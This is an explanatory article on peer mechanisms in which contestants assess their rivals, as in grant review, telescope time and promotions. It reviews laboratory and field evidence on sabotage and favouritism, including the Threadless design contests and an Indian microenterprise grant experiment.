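# Eliciting truthful peer assessments when peers compete for the same reward

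## When the people who judge also compete

In a peer mechanism, the contestants for a reward also supply the assessments that decide who gets it. Funders award research grants this way, observatories share out telescope time, and some employers and universities use peer assessments to decide promotions and coursework marks. Contestants often know things about each other that no outsider does, but each has a reason to misreport them.

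*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of the research, illustrates the problem with three people, *a*, *b* and *c*, who compete for a single prize. Each may nominate anyone but themselves. The person with the most nominations wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose that *a* nominates *b* and *c*, *b* nominates *c*, and *c* nominates *b*. Then *b* and *c* tie with two nominations each, and each has an even chance of winning. If *c* doesn't nominate *b*, however, *b* has only one nomination and *c* wins outright. So *c* has a reason to withhold the nomination even if *c* believes that *b* deserves the prize.

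*b* can reason in the same way. If both of them hold back, they tie again with one nomination each, and the organiser loses two of the four honest nominations. If *a* also hands in a blank ballot, all three tie on zero, and *a*, whom nobody nominated even when everyone was honest, has a one-in-three chance of the prize.

### Why ask competitors at all

Competitors are asked to judge each other mainly because they often know things that outsiders don't. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, has had applicants for its fellowships on AI and science review each other's proposals. The field was too new to have many established experts, and UKRI (2025) concluded that applicants "may be the best placed to judge other applications". For similar reasons, some schemes ask villagers which households most need aid, or business owners which of their neighbours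 would make good use of a loan.

Peers do not always know as much as organisers hope. Olckers and Walsh describe a study in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, in which residents ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. The rankings were often inconsistent and correlated only weakly with other measures of wealth. In another study, residents agreed about who was needy, but their rankings reflected long-term circumstances and missed the people in immediate need.

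Workload is the other reason to have applicants judge one another. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed that astronomers who apply for telescope time should rank one another's applications. Merrifield had 113 applications to read at the time, which at 20 minutes each would have filled a working week before the panel met. The ALMA observatory in Chile has used a scheme of this kind since 2021. Its panels had grown to 158 reviewers, each with roughly 100 proposals to read. Now the proposing teams supply the reviewers, about 1,100 in recent rounds, and each reviewer ranks proposals in sets of ten. A team whose reviewer misses the deadline loses its own proposal.

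Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, found that the new rankings largely reproduce the broad patterns of the old panels' rankings, for example across regions. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it cannot show whether particular reviewers pushed their rivals down.

Using applicants as reviewers also makes it practical to assign more reviewers to each proposal. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that in a UKRI trial, scoring consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, where 1 is the highest agreement. The process was also 53 to 65% faster than a typical call. Wider use of the method is among the changes UKRI is making to grant assessment from October 2026.

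An instructor with thousands of online students cannot mark every assignment, so each student marks a few. Peer assessment is more delicate when it informs promotions, because colleagues see work that managers miss but may want the same job. In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied such assessments at a professional service firm in China and found a bias against the more competent competitors.

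### What assessors hand in

A report is what an assessor submits, which may differ from what they believe. Most schemes ask assessors to nominate one or more peers, rank peers in strict order, or give each peer a numerical score. ALMA asks for rankings. The rules for a recent UKRI grant call, *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026), have applicant teams review six to ten rival bids and score each from 1 to 6.

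The choice between nominations, rankings and scores affects how much information assessors can convey. Suppose an assessor privately rates three proposals at 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. If she may nominate two, she names the first two, and nobody learns which she prefers. A ranking shows her order, but not that the first two are close and the third is far behind. Olckers and Walsh report that students in one peer-grading system complained that ranking could not distinguish a near tie from a pair in which one submission did not work at all. Scores give the most detail, provided that the organiser knows how each assessor uses the scale.

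Whether assessors score or rank their peers also affects how they can cheat. An assessor who gives scores can mark down every rival at once, while one who ranks has to put one of them first and so must choose which rivals to place low.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Suppose an assessor gives a rival bid 2 out of 6 and everyone else gives it 5. The assessor may be lying, which means deliberately reporting a score that differs from what they believe. They may have made an honest error, misunderstanding the proposal and faithfully reporting their mistaken belief. They may have harsh standards and give a 2 to anything they consider average. Or they may be careless, skimming the bid and putting down a number without forming a real opinion.

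A low score may reflect harsh standards, carelessness or a lie, and comparing it with other scores can sometimes show which. A harsh assessor gives everyone lower marks but keeps them in the same order, so using rankings instead of scores removes the effect. A careless assessor gives scores that have little relation to quality and are too high about as often as too low. A dishonest assessor's scores should serve the assessor's own interests, so the most useful evidence compares how people assess competitors and non-competitors, or how they assess others when the result matters to them and when it does not.

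Disagreement alone is weak evidence of sabotage. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Svege (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual reviewers, such as habitual severity. About 24% came from the applications, some of which divide reviewers more than others, and 55% was unexplained. An organiser who treated every outlying score as sabotage would mostly punish honest people.

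Carelessness is easier to document. ALMA's reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews in the 2025 round as low quality.

Merrifield and Saari tried to distinguish bad assessors from good ones by measuring how closely each assessor's ranking matched the combined list. They added up how many places each application moved between the two, then rescaled the total so that perfect agreement gave 1 and a complete reversal gave 0. A random ranking scores about one third on average. In a simulation with 100 applicants, of whom 85% were competent, 10% ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their order, the measure distinguished the groups fairly easily.

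However, a sensible cheat would not reverse the whole list. An assessor with eight applications might move one strong rival from second place to last and otherwise agree with the consensus. The rival moves six places and six other applications move one place each, which gives a score of 0.625. Merrifield and Saari suggest, as an example, rewarding assessors who score above 0.6, so this assessor would earn a reward.

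### What an assessor stands to gain

Most formal models assume that contestants care only about their own chance of winning, as Olckers and Walsh point out, but field studies repeatedly find that people help friends and relatives. The formula below separates the different motives. It is an organising device and does not come from the literature.

> **An assessor's payoff = value of the own chance of winning + weighted value of others' chances + official payment for the report + side payment − discomfort of lying**

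The first term is the value of the reward multiplied by the assessor's probability of getting it. The second is the same product for each other contestant, weighted by how much the assessor cares about them (positive for a friend, zero for a stranger, negative for an enemy). An official payment is anything, not just money, that the rules give or take away because of the report. For example, Merrifield and Saari propose moving an assessor's own application a modest number of places up the combined list if the assessor's ranking comes close to that list. A side payment is money or another benefit that someone gives the assessor outside the rules. The last term covers guilt and any other private dislike of lying.

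If the prize in the three-person example is worth £1,000, an honest ballot gives *c* an even chance of winning it, or an expected £500. Leaving *b* off the ballot makes *c* certain to win, so *c* gains £500 through the first term alone. This is sabotage, which means reporting a rival as worse than one believes in order to improve one's own chance.

If *c* likes *b* and values *b*'s success half as much as *c*'s own, the omission is less tempting. It costs *b* £500 in expected winnings, which *c* feels as a loss of £250, so *c*'s net gain falls to £250. Either discomfort that *c* finds as bad as losing more than £250, or an official payment of more than £250 made only for an honest ballot, would keep *c* honest.

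While the other two report honestly, *a* cannot win, but can make *b* win outright by dropping *c* from the ballot. If *a* is a friend of *b*, *a* might do this for nothing, even while thinking *c* just as good. This is favouritism, and it works through the second term. If *a* has no feelings about either of them, *b* could pay *a* to do it, since the omission is worth £500 to *b* and the only drawback for *a* is the discomfort of lying. Assessors with nothing to win have no motive for sabotage, but they can be the cheapest to bribe.

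### Truth, strategy and equilibrium

Some remedies depend on ground truth, an independent measure of quality that the organiser can check reports against. For example, an instructor's mark for an essay can be used to check the marks that students gave it. In other cases, peers may agree on the answer but the organiser cannot measure it, as when neighbours all know which household is poorest. There may also be no single right answer. Merrifield and Saari doubt that anyone could objectively rank a study of quasars against a study of planets around other stars.

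In game theory, a dominant strategy is a report that serves the assessor at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else reports. For a contestant in the three-person example who cares only about winning, leaving the ballot blank is a dominant strategy, because nominating someone else can never improve their chances and sometimes reduces them. An organiser would like honest reporting to be the dominant strategy instead.

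A truthful equilibrium is a weaker requirement, under which honest reporting is each assessor's best choice provided the others are honest. Suppose two assessors read the same proposal, and a funder pays each of them £10 if they both call it "strong" or both call it "weak". Half of all proposals are strong, and each assessor, working alone, judges correctly nine times in ten. An assessor who thinks the proposal is strong can expect an honest partner to agree 82% of the time. The assessor can therefore expect £8.20 from reporting honestly and £1.80 from lying, so neither gains by lying while the other is honest.

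But the two assessors could also say "strong" every time without reading anything. They would always match, and each would collect the full £10, which is more than they would earn by being honest in this example. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because neither assessor could earn more by changing alone, and their reports don't depend on the work they are assessing.

Theorists usually judge payment schemes by the kind of truthful equilibrium they create and the assumptions it needs. According to *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021), these criteria are not enough to pick the best scheme for a given setting, and in many applications paying people fairly matters at least as much.

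### Three families of remedy

Olckers and Walsh group the remedies into three types. Impartial rules prevent an assessor's report from changing their own chance of the reward. Audits try to detect and punish manipulation. Rewards for truth pay assessors for honest reports, which are checked against ground truth or compared with other people's reports, as in a field experiment with entrepreneurs in India.

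An impartial rule makes the first term of the formula the same whatever the assessor reports, which removes the motive for sabotage. Friendship and bribes can still sway the assessor. The rule also gives no one a reason to be honest, because a contestant who cares only about winning does equally well with the truth, a lie or a blank ballot. Some theorists therefore assume that people prefer the truth when they lose nothing by telling it, which amounts to a small but positive discomfort of lying.

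Rewards for truth raise the official payment for honest reports, and a large enough reward can outweigh any other motive. Audits reduce the payoff from lying because assessors who are caught can be fined or lose their own chance of winning. But auditors must be able to recognise a lie, which is difficult because honest assessors disagree so much.

An organiser can combine the families. UKRI acknowledges that applicants may score rivals low for tactical reasons. It splits the bids into two pools and has the applicants in each pool review only bids from the other, so their scores cannot affect the ranking of their own bid. It also uses moderators, and an applicant who gives consistently low scores without clear justification may lose their own bid.

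## Marking down rivals

UKRI's precautions guard against what economists call sabotage, a term that also covers destroying a colleague's work and dirty play in football. In a peer mechanism, sabotage is a false report about a rival.

To establish sabotage by report, a study has to show that the assessor and the person assessed compete for the same reward, that the assessor gave a lower report than they believed was accurate, and that they did so in order to win. Lowering a report out of spite or envy does not count, and neither does a sincere but biased view of a competitor's work. Researchers can usually see who competes with whom, but they have to infer beliefs and motives from comparisons.

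Some studies compare rivals' ratings with those of disinterested raters, or compare the same rater's reports with and without a stake. Others compare reports with an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key. An outside measure can show that a report is too low, but the assessor may have made a mistake. The most convincing design therefore uses an outside measure and varies whether the reports affect the prize. Mistakes and harsh standards should be about equally common either way, so if reports fall further below the measure when they affect the prize, the prize is the likely reason.

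### Envelopes and sums

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) used this combined design in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Tournaments and Office Politics*. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes completing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Afterwards the students walked round the room, counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and graded the quality of one envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the outcome, to count all the envelopes and judge whether the post could deliver them. Output is the count multiplied by the quality grade, so ten envelopes of quality 0.9 count as nine.

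Under the piece rate, students earned $1 for each quality-adjusted envelope. In the tournaments, the student with the highest output also received a $25 bonus. In one tournament, only the experimenter's assessment counted. In the other, pay and the bonus depended on the average of eight assessments, seven of them from competitors.

| Pay scheme | Output per student, by the letter carrier's assessment | Competitors' reports compared with the letter carrier's |
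|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 11.1 | Slightly higher, within the range of chance |
| Tournament, experimenter's assessment counts | 12.3 | 0.95 lower |
| Tournament, competitors' reports count | 9.6 | 2.03 lower |

Students marked each other down by about one envelope even when their reports affected nobody's pay, although this gap is only marginally significant. They could not have been doing this to win the bonus, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest it was an emotional response to competition. When the reports did count, the gap doubled. If the two effects simply add up, strategy accounts for 53% of this larger gap. Someone who could compare the reports only with the letter carrier's figures would have estimated about twice as much sabotage as there really was.

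The counts are better evidence of lying than the quality grades. A student may sincerely find a rival's handwriting hard to read, but honest mistakes in counting a dozen envelopes are unlikely, especially if they always favour the person counting. Almost 80% of counts matched the letter carrier's under the piece rate, but fewer than half did in the tournament where competitors' reports affected the result. Students systematically undercounted only in that tournament, and only when the other student had produced more than they had. They typically reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three.

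A student who cared only about money would have reported zero for everyone. Only nine of roughly 280 reports in that tournament did so, which suggests that most people find blatant lying uncomfortable.

The students also worked less when competitors' reports counted. The bonus alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per student over the piece rate. Counting competitors' reports lowered it by about 2.5 envelopes, to below the piece-rate level, and the quality of the work fell slightly. The version published in 2010 likewise concludes that tournaments increase effort only when there is no office politics.

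Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lost effort to distrust. In the tournament where competitors' reports counted, only 60% of students said they had expected others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. Controlling for these expectations eliminates the fall in output. However, students reported their expectations at the end of the session, after they had inspected and assessed each other's work, so some who had produced little may have blamed their competitors in hindsight.

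*Gender Quotas, Competitions, and Peer Review* (Leibbrandt, Wang and Foo, 2015) used a task whose answers were either right or wrong. In Melbourne, 200 participants in groups of two women and two men spent five minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. The two highest scorers in each group would earn $1 per correct answer and the others nothing. Each participant used a key to mark the other three answer sheets, and one of the three reports on each person, drawn at random, became that person's official score. Participants knew that nobody would check their marking during the experiment.

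Of the reports, 43.3% were too low, 45.3% were accurate and 11.3% were too high. Some of the low reports may have been accidental, since 12.5% of all reports were only one or two answers short. But a typical participant had solved about a dozen sums, and 30.8% of reports were short by three or more. In 10% of all reports, the score given was zero. Accidental errors should also go in both directions, but low reports outnumbered high ones by almost four to one.

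In half of the groups, at least one of the two winners had to be a woman. The higher-scoring woman won automatically, and the other prize went to the best of the remaining three. So a woman was sure to win if she beat the other woman, while a man had to beat both the other man and the lower-scoring woman. Participants could tell men's answer sheets from women's by the colour of the paper.

The reports largely followed these incentives. With the quota, women under-reported the other woman's score by 14.4% on average. Without it, they under-reported women's scores by only 3.8% and men's by 12.2%. Men marked down both sexes about equally, with or without the quota. Women with the quota also over-reported men's scores by 9.9%, even though this could only hurt their own chances of winning. Leibbrandt and colleagues suggest that some wanted to help men overcome the disadvantage of the quota.

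Overall, the quota groups under-reported women's scores by 25.1% and men's by 3.9%. Part of this gap arose because two of each woman's three assessors were men, who marked down more heavily than women did. But the groups without a quota had the same mix of men and women, and they marked women down slightly less than men.

Participants were also less willing to compete when their peers reported the scores. Given a choice between the tournament and a safe 50 cents per correct answer, 59% chose the tournament when the experimenters did the marking and 46% when their peers did. Without peer marking, the quota raised the share of women who chose to compete from 46% to 66%. With peer marking, the share was 38% without the quota and 48% with it, which was not a reliable difference.

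### Pictures in an exhibition

Peer mechanisms often deal with work that has no correct answer. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) simulated scientific publishing on a small scale. As Balietti describes in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation), 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they also scored three pictures by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for their creators.

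In one condition, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the competitive condition, the creators of displayed pictures split the reward, so each additional displayed picture left less for the others. Reviewers competed directly only with people who had chosen the same exhibition, which made it possible to compare how they treated rivals and non-rivals. Balietti reports that some reviewers deliberately marked down their direct competitors. Reviewers also agreed with each other less under competition.

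The researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people online to judge the quality of the pictures independently. Competition had made the pictures more innovative and more varied, though not significantly more creative. It also led to more rejections, but these did not raise the average quality of the accepted pictures, because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones. Without competition, they accepted more of the poor ones.

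Balietti told Times Higher Education that participants' game-playing was the most likely reason good pictures suffered. That is plausible, given how reviewers treated their direct competitors. But competition also changed the pictures, and honest reviewers may disagree more about unusual work, so some good pictures may have failed for that reason.

Balietti and colleagues suggest that their results could explain why many ground-breaking studies end up in lesser journals. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants lost money each time a competitor succeeded, while a scientist who reviews a rival's paper may lose little or nothing when a journal accepts it.

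### Designers, colleagues and coaches

Field studies have higher stakes and more experienced assessors, but researchers have less control over who competes. The largest, *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024), examines Threadless, a company that ran weekly T-shirt design contests. Designers rated each other's entries from 0 to 5 stars, and the company chose winners from the highest-rated designs. Individual ratings stayed secret. The data cover 38 million ratings by about 75,000 designers in 511 contests between 2001 and 2011.

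Many designers rated entries in weeks when they had not entered a design. Riedl and colleagues could therefore compare how the same person rated when competing and when not, and how entrants and non-entrants rated the same design. If raters gave more zero-star ratings when they were competing, the researchers counted the increase as a sign of sabotage.

On average, designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give zero stars when they were competing. Competing designers were lenient towards weaker entrants, but skilled designers became up to 6 percentage points more likely to give zero stars to other skilled designers. This effect is largest at the top of the skill range, where there are few designers.

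A change in the prize helps to show why entrants marked down their rivals. In 2005 Threadless doubled the weekly prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced the change on the day it took effect. Over the next six months, entrants' probability of giving zero stars rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to non-entrants'. Design quality also rose, which makes it harder to argue that the entries deserved the lower ratings. Before the change, entrants had been 3.7 percentage points less likely than non-entrants to give zero stars, so they remained more lenient on average after it. The larger prize made them less generous, which fits strategic rating but doesn't mean that most of them were sabotaging rivals.

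A modest amount of sabotage can still change results if raters aim it at the strongest entries. Riedl and colleagues estimate that without sabotage, 12% of contests would have had a different winner and 48% a different top three. Designers also rated their own work, and 97% of these ratings were five stars. Because most designers did this, the inflated marks largely cancelled out, and removing them would have changed the winner in only 1.4% of contests.

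Sabotage was also associated with whether designers entered the next contest. Among the least skilled fifth, those who had suffered one standard deviation more sabotage were about 16% less likely to enter. Among the most skilled fifth, they were about 12% more likely to. Riedl and colleagues think that strong designers find fierce competition engaging.

Huang and colleagues found a similar mixture of harshness and generosity at the Chinese professional service firm. Employees rated everyone in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, they had to rank in the top half of their own level in the department and meet fixed requirements, such as attendance and project experience. The researchers could therefore use the fixed requirements as a sign of merit that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

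Meeting the requirements raised an employee's rating from colleagues of other ranks by 0.17 points. It lowered the rating from colleagues of the same rank, who were competing for the same promotions, by 0.33 points. Honest raters would seem to have little reason to think less of someone for qualifying.

Most of the difference comes from generosity to unqualified employees, although Huang and colleagues describe it as denigrating qualified rivals. Same-rank colleagues rated unqualified employees 0.44 points higher than other raters did, and qualified employees only 0.06 points lower. The firm used relative rankings, so inflating a weak colleague's score hurts a strong one just as a low mark would. Huang and colleagues suggest the generosity may also disguise the bias against strong rivals. But colleagues of the same rank may simply be friends who become less generous out of envy once someone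 moves ahead, which would produce the same numbers as strategy.

The effect on promotions appears to have been small. When the researchers recalculated the rankings without the same-rank ratings, the predicted chance of promotion stayed the same for almost half the employees and typically changed by several percentage points for the rest. Colleagues of other ranks supplied most of the information, and their average rating was almost identical to the overall average.

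In both field studies, competitors rated strong rivals harshly and weak ones leniently. An organiser who checked only whether competitors gave lower scores on average would have found no problem at Threadless, and would have concluded that same-rank raters at the Chinese firm were fairly generous.

College football coaches in the United States vote in a poll that ranks the country's top 25 teams, and their own teams can gain or lose from the result. Kotchen and Potoski (2014), in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, examined the ballots from 2005 to 2010 and concluded that these conflicts of interest distort the coaches' evaluations. Many coaches ranked the same teams, their private interests were measurable, and computer rankings provided a benchmark free of those interests. This is good evidence that experienced assessors bend their reports to suit themselves, even in a well-known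 public poll. It is weaker evidence of sabotage, because a coach who moves one team up a ranking has to move another down, so a rival's low place may be a side effect of favouring another team.

### A low score that an outsider would also give

Comparing a rival's score with that of an outsider who has no stake can't show whether the rival is being honest. Suppose both give a proposal 2 out of 6. The rival's score is honest if the rival thinks the proposal deserves 2, even though the low score helps the rival, but it is sabotage if the rival privately thinks the proposal deserves 4.

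With many reports, researchers can estimate how many more low scores rivals give than outsiders would. Suppose outsiders would give zero stars to 20% of strong designs and rivals give zero stars to 26%, a gap as large as the biggest one at Threadless. Then 20 of every 26 zeros from rivals would have occurred anyway. If nothing else distinguishes the reports, an organiser who punished a rival for giving one of these zeros would be wrong about three times out of four. Riedl and colleagues also stress that their method can identify sabotage only probabilistically.

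Looking at several reports by the same assessor helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose an honest assessor is as likely to score each proposal below the other reviewers' typical score as above it. The chance of scoring five rivals in a row below that score is then 1 in 32, or about 3%. This looks suspicious in one person, but in a scheme with 1,100 honest assessors, about as many as ALMA has, roughly 34 would do this by chance.

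Outsiders' scores may also be the wrong standard, since a rival in the same narrow field may notice a flaw that outsiders miss. The rival's score will then be lower but more accurate. The Threadless study largely avoids this problem because its outsiders were also designers, often the same people in a different week. The problem remains for a grant funder who compares rivals with general reviewers.

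An organiser who wants firmer evidence could have applicants score some proposals from their own competition and some from a separate one, chosen at random from the same field, so that only the assessor's stake differs. If many assessors were harsher on their own competition, differences in expertise or proposal quality would be unlikely to explain it. This would show a problem with the scheme, though it would rarely prove that a particular person had lied.

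### What makes sabotage more likely

Of the conditions thought to increase marking down, larger rewards have the best evidence. It comes from the doubled prize at Threadless and from the envelope experiment, in which participants marked rivals down more when their reports could decide the bonus. Researchers also expect more sabotage when there are few contestants, when the race is close and when quality is a matter of opinion, but the evidence for these conditions is patchier.

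Marking down a rival helps the assessor more when there are few contestants, because everyone except that rival shares the benefit. Riedl and colleagues use a standard model, the Tullock contest, in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of all the points awarded. Suppose everyone has 10 points, and one assessor takes 2 points from one rival. With three contestants, the assessor's chance rises from 10/30 to 10/28, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. With thirty, it rises from 10/300 to 10/298, a gain of about 0.02 percentage points.

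The gain shrinks less as the field grows if the assessor can mark down every rival. Taking 2 points from each rival adds 5.1 percentage points to the assessor's chance of winning with three contestants and 0.8 with thirty. The gain therefore depends on how many rivals each person assesses as well as on the size of the field.

Researchers have found sabotage in laboratory groups of four and eight, and in Threadless contests that averaged 407 entries. These settings differ in too many other ways to show how the number of competitors affects sabotage. Carpenter and colleagues mention earlier experiments that varied the number of competitors, but in most of that research sabotage meant destroying other people's output rather than giving a false report.

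An assessor has more reason to lie when one lower score could change the winner. At Threadless, sabotage would have changed the winner in 25% of close contests, compared with 12% of all contests. But the same amount of sabotage changes more results when entries are close, so these figures don't show that people sabotage more in close races. In the envelope experiment, students undercounted most when a rival was well ahead of them. The quota experiment better supports the underlying idea, since women marked down the one competitor they needed to beat.

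**Subjective quality.** Carpenter and colleagues expected saboteurs to prefer the quality grades, because an unfair grade is easier to excuse than a false count. The grades did vary more than the counts, and students lowered them even for rivals who had not outproduced them. But participants in Melbourne misreported sums with the answer key in front of them, so clear answers do not ensure honesty. No experiment described here varied only how subjective the assessment was, with the same task and prize. Sabotage is also harder to measure in subjective work, because the outside measure is a matter of opinion too.

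Secrecy may matter as much as any of these. The designers' individual ratings stayed hidden, the Chinese firm promised its raters anonymity, and the participants in Melbourne knew that nobody could trace a false score to them. INSEAD Knowledge describes a community where members had to worry about retaliation, and candidates there gave negative evaluations only to inactive members. Making reports public might therefore reduce sabotage, but it might also lead assessors to withhold honest criticism.

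## Favouring friends and family: a field experiment in India

Favouritism means reporting that a friend, relative or ally is better than one believes they are, without being paid for it. Unlike sabotage, it can persist when the report no longer affects the assessor's own chance of winning.

Suppose a tailor withdraws from a contest for a £1,000 grant but still has the casting vote between her cousin and a baker. She thinks the baker would make better use of the money. If she values her cousin's success a third as much as her own, voting for her cousin is worth £333 to her, and her only reason not to is her discomfort at lying. UKRI splits applicants into two pools so that the scores they give cannot affect their own ranking, but this would not remove her incentive to favour her cousin if her cousin's bid were in the pool she reviewed.

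Favouritism is also hard to distinguish from inside knowledge, since a friend may rate a shopkeeper highly because she has watched him work late for years. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, studied favouritism among people who knew each other well and whose circumstances the researchers had already surveyed. They also varied whether people's reports about each other could affect who received money.

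### Neighbours at the town hall

The experiment took place in Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in the Indian state of Maharashtra. In 2015 the researchers went door to door in nine poor, crowded neighbourhoods on its outskirts, looking for households with a business that had at most $1,000 of capital and no paid permanent staff. They found 1,576, of which 1,345 took part. Many of the owners were tailors, grocers or food sellers. The average profit across all the owners was about Rs 4,500 a month, and each grant was worth Rs 6,000 ($100).

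The researchers sorted the owners by location into 274 groups, most with five members. Group members knew each other well. On average, they had visited another member of their group 22 times in the previous 30 days, according to the study's fuller working version, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020). Two-thirds named at least one other member as a relative or close friend.

One group at a time came to the town hall. Each member received 20 lottery tickets and sat behind a privacy screen with a surveyor, who showed animated videos explaining the task. The members then ranked everyone in the group, themselves included. After a practice question about education, they ranked people by how much monthly profit each would gain from a Rs 6,000 grant, a gain economists call the return to capital. Later questions covered household income and assets, and the profits each person would earn after receiving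 a grant. At the end, the members put their tickets into an urn, and a blindfolded member drew the winners. Each group had one or two grants, so about a third of the participants won.

The researchers randomly assigned whole groups to the eight combinations of three treatments. Surveyors told half of the groups that the person ranked highest on each question would receive extra lottery tickets, and told the others that the rankings were only for research. Half of the groups ranked in private. In the others, members knew that after each question they would sit in a circle with their answers where everyone could read them. Surveyors also told half of the groups that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra Rs 100 on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. The rest received a flat payment for their time.

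Every group ranked returns to capital before hearing about extra tickets, so nobody made that ranking with grants at stake. The researchers tested the effects of stakes and payments only on the rankings of income, profits and assets.

### What the neighbours knew

Nobody can observe one person's return to a grant, because that would mean knowing what the same person would have earned without it. The lottery let the researchers estimate returns for groups instead, by comparing winners with losers among owners whom their neighbours had ranked similarly.

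On average, a grant raised monthly income by 9.4% of its value. For owners whom their neighbours ranked in the top third, the estimated monthly return was 24 to 30%, depending on whether the researchers used profits or income. For the bottom third, they could not distinguish the return from zero. Hussam and colleagues calculate that using the rankings to choose the winners would have roughly tripled the total return.

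That calculation uses rankings from people who had no reason to think their answers affected the grants. If knowing that their answers mattered had made the rankings a third less informative, and the top group's advantage over the average had shrunk in proportion, that group's return would have been about 19 to 23% a month, still twice the average. This is only an illustration, since the experiment did not test that scenario.

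Each additional neighbour's report made the rankings better at predicting returns, up to the four available in a group of five. Adding people's rankings of themselves made little difference. Each group also named the member it thought was best informed, but the published appendix, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2021), shows no sign that this person's rankings were more accurate.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data for the Institute for Replication, which checks published economics. They reproduced the main findings, which held up when they treated extreme values differently, dropped some statistical controls and divided the owners into quarters instead of thirds. They also found a coding error in the comparison between neighbours' rankings and facts a survey could collect, such as education, past profits and business assets.

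Hussam and colleagues issued a correction in August 2023. In the corrected figures, owners whom a statistical model placed in the top third using the survey facts alone had a return of 25.8% a month, measured by profits, compared with 24.2% for the neighbours' top third. Combining the two sources raised the figure to 37.8%. A lender who could use only one source would therefore do slightly better with the survey, but the neighbours' assessments still add useful information. Some accessible accounts predate the correction. *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in policy experiments, still gives a return of only 13.6% for the survey facts.

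### What changed when grants were at stake

To measure accuracy, the researchers converted both the rankings and the outcomes into percentiles. Perfect knowledge would give an accuracy of 1, and an accuracy of 0.24 means that someone whom neighbours ranked 10 percentile points higher was, on average, 2.4 percentile points higher on the outcome.

The outcomes came from a survey that the owners had answered before they knew about the ranking exercise. Surveyors checked that households owned the assets they listed, but the researchers had only the owners' statements about income and future profits. Owners who boast to both neighbours and surveyors would make the neighbours look better informed than they are, but this can't easily explain a difference between randomly formed groups.

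Without stakes, the average ranking from a person's neighbours had an accuracy of 0.237. With stakes, accuracy was 0.071 lower, a loss of 30%. For individual rankings, the loss was 34%. The published article gives a range of 27 to 35%, which matches the spread of results when the two ranking formats described below are analysed separately. The 0.071 drop has a standard error of 0.037, so the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%.

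The researchers had collected most of these rankings in two formats. In the first, called zero-sum, participants put the members of their group in order, so moving one person up meant moving another down. In the second, they said which fifth of the whole community each person belonged to, so they could put everyone in the top fifth. Accuracy fell by 27% with stakes in the zero-sum format and by 34% in the other, a difference well within the range of chance. A zero-sum ranking prevents an assessor from placing everybody at the top, but the assessor can still help a cousin by moving a few other people down.

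The overall loss also averages over large differences between the treatments. The table below shows how accurately people ranked others in each of the eight combinations, calculated by adding up the coefficients that Hussam and colleagues report in the 2020 version.

| How the group reported | Accuracy without stakes | Accuracy with stakes |
|---|---|---|
| In private, no truth payment | 0.15 | 0.12 |
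| In private, truth payment | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| In public, no truth payment | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| In public, truth payment | 0.21 | 0.16 |

About 70% of the total fall in accuracy comes from the groups that reported in public without payment. In the private, unpaid groups, which most resemble an ordinary secret ballot, accuracy fell by only 0.03, far too little to distinguish from chance. Each combination contained only about 34 groups, so any single figure in the table may be well off. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that stakes reduced accuracy across all the conditions together, but much weaker evidence that they would reduce a secret ballot's accuracy by a third.

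### Whom they favoured

Participants stated how they were related to each member of their group. They also named every other member's closest friend in the group, so the researchers did not have to rely on people to declare their own friendships.

In the private, unpaid groups, participants ranked their relatives above other people, by 0.47 of a point on the five-point scale without stakes and 0.32 with them. For closest friends, the gap was 0.34 without stakes and 0.06 with them, according to the published appendix.

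These figures don't fit the usual summary of the study. In their VoxDev article *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), the researchers wrote that people whose reports could influence the grants favoured family and friends more than people whose reports could not. The published estimates suggest the opposite. For relatives, the difference between the two settings could be chance. For closest friends, the gap was about 2.7 standard errors smaller when grants were at stake, which is harder to attribute to chance.

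A high rank for a relative may also be honest. Relatives who live close together may be better off than their neighbours, and the analysis does not adjust for the true income or assets of the person ranked. The effects of the treatments are more revealing, because the treatments cannot have changed how rich anyone's relatives or friends were. Without stakes, public reporting removed almost all of the extra rank for relatives. Truth payments removed about three-quarters of the extra rank for closest friends. This suggests that much of the generosity was insincere, even though the participants believed that it could not win anybody a grant. They may have been showing loyalty, or avoiding the awkwardness of telling a stranger that a brother was poor.

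When rankings had consequences, neither treatment had a detectable effect on the ranks given to relatives or closest friends. The claim that payments curb favouritism therefore rests mainly on evidence from groups whose rankings had no consequences.

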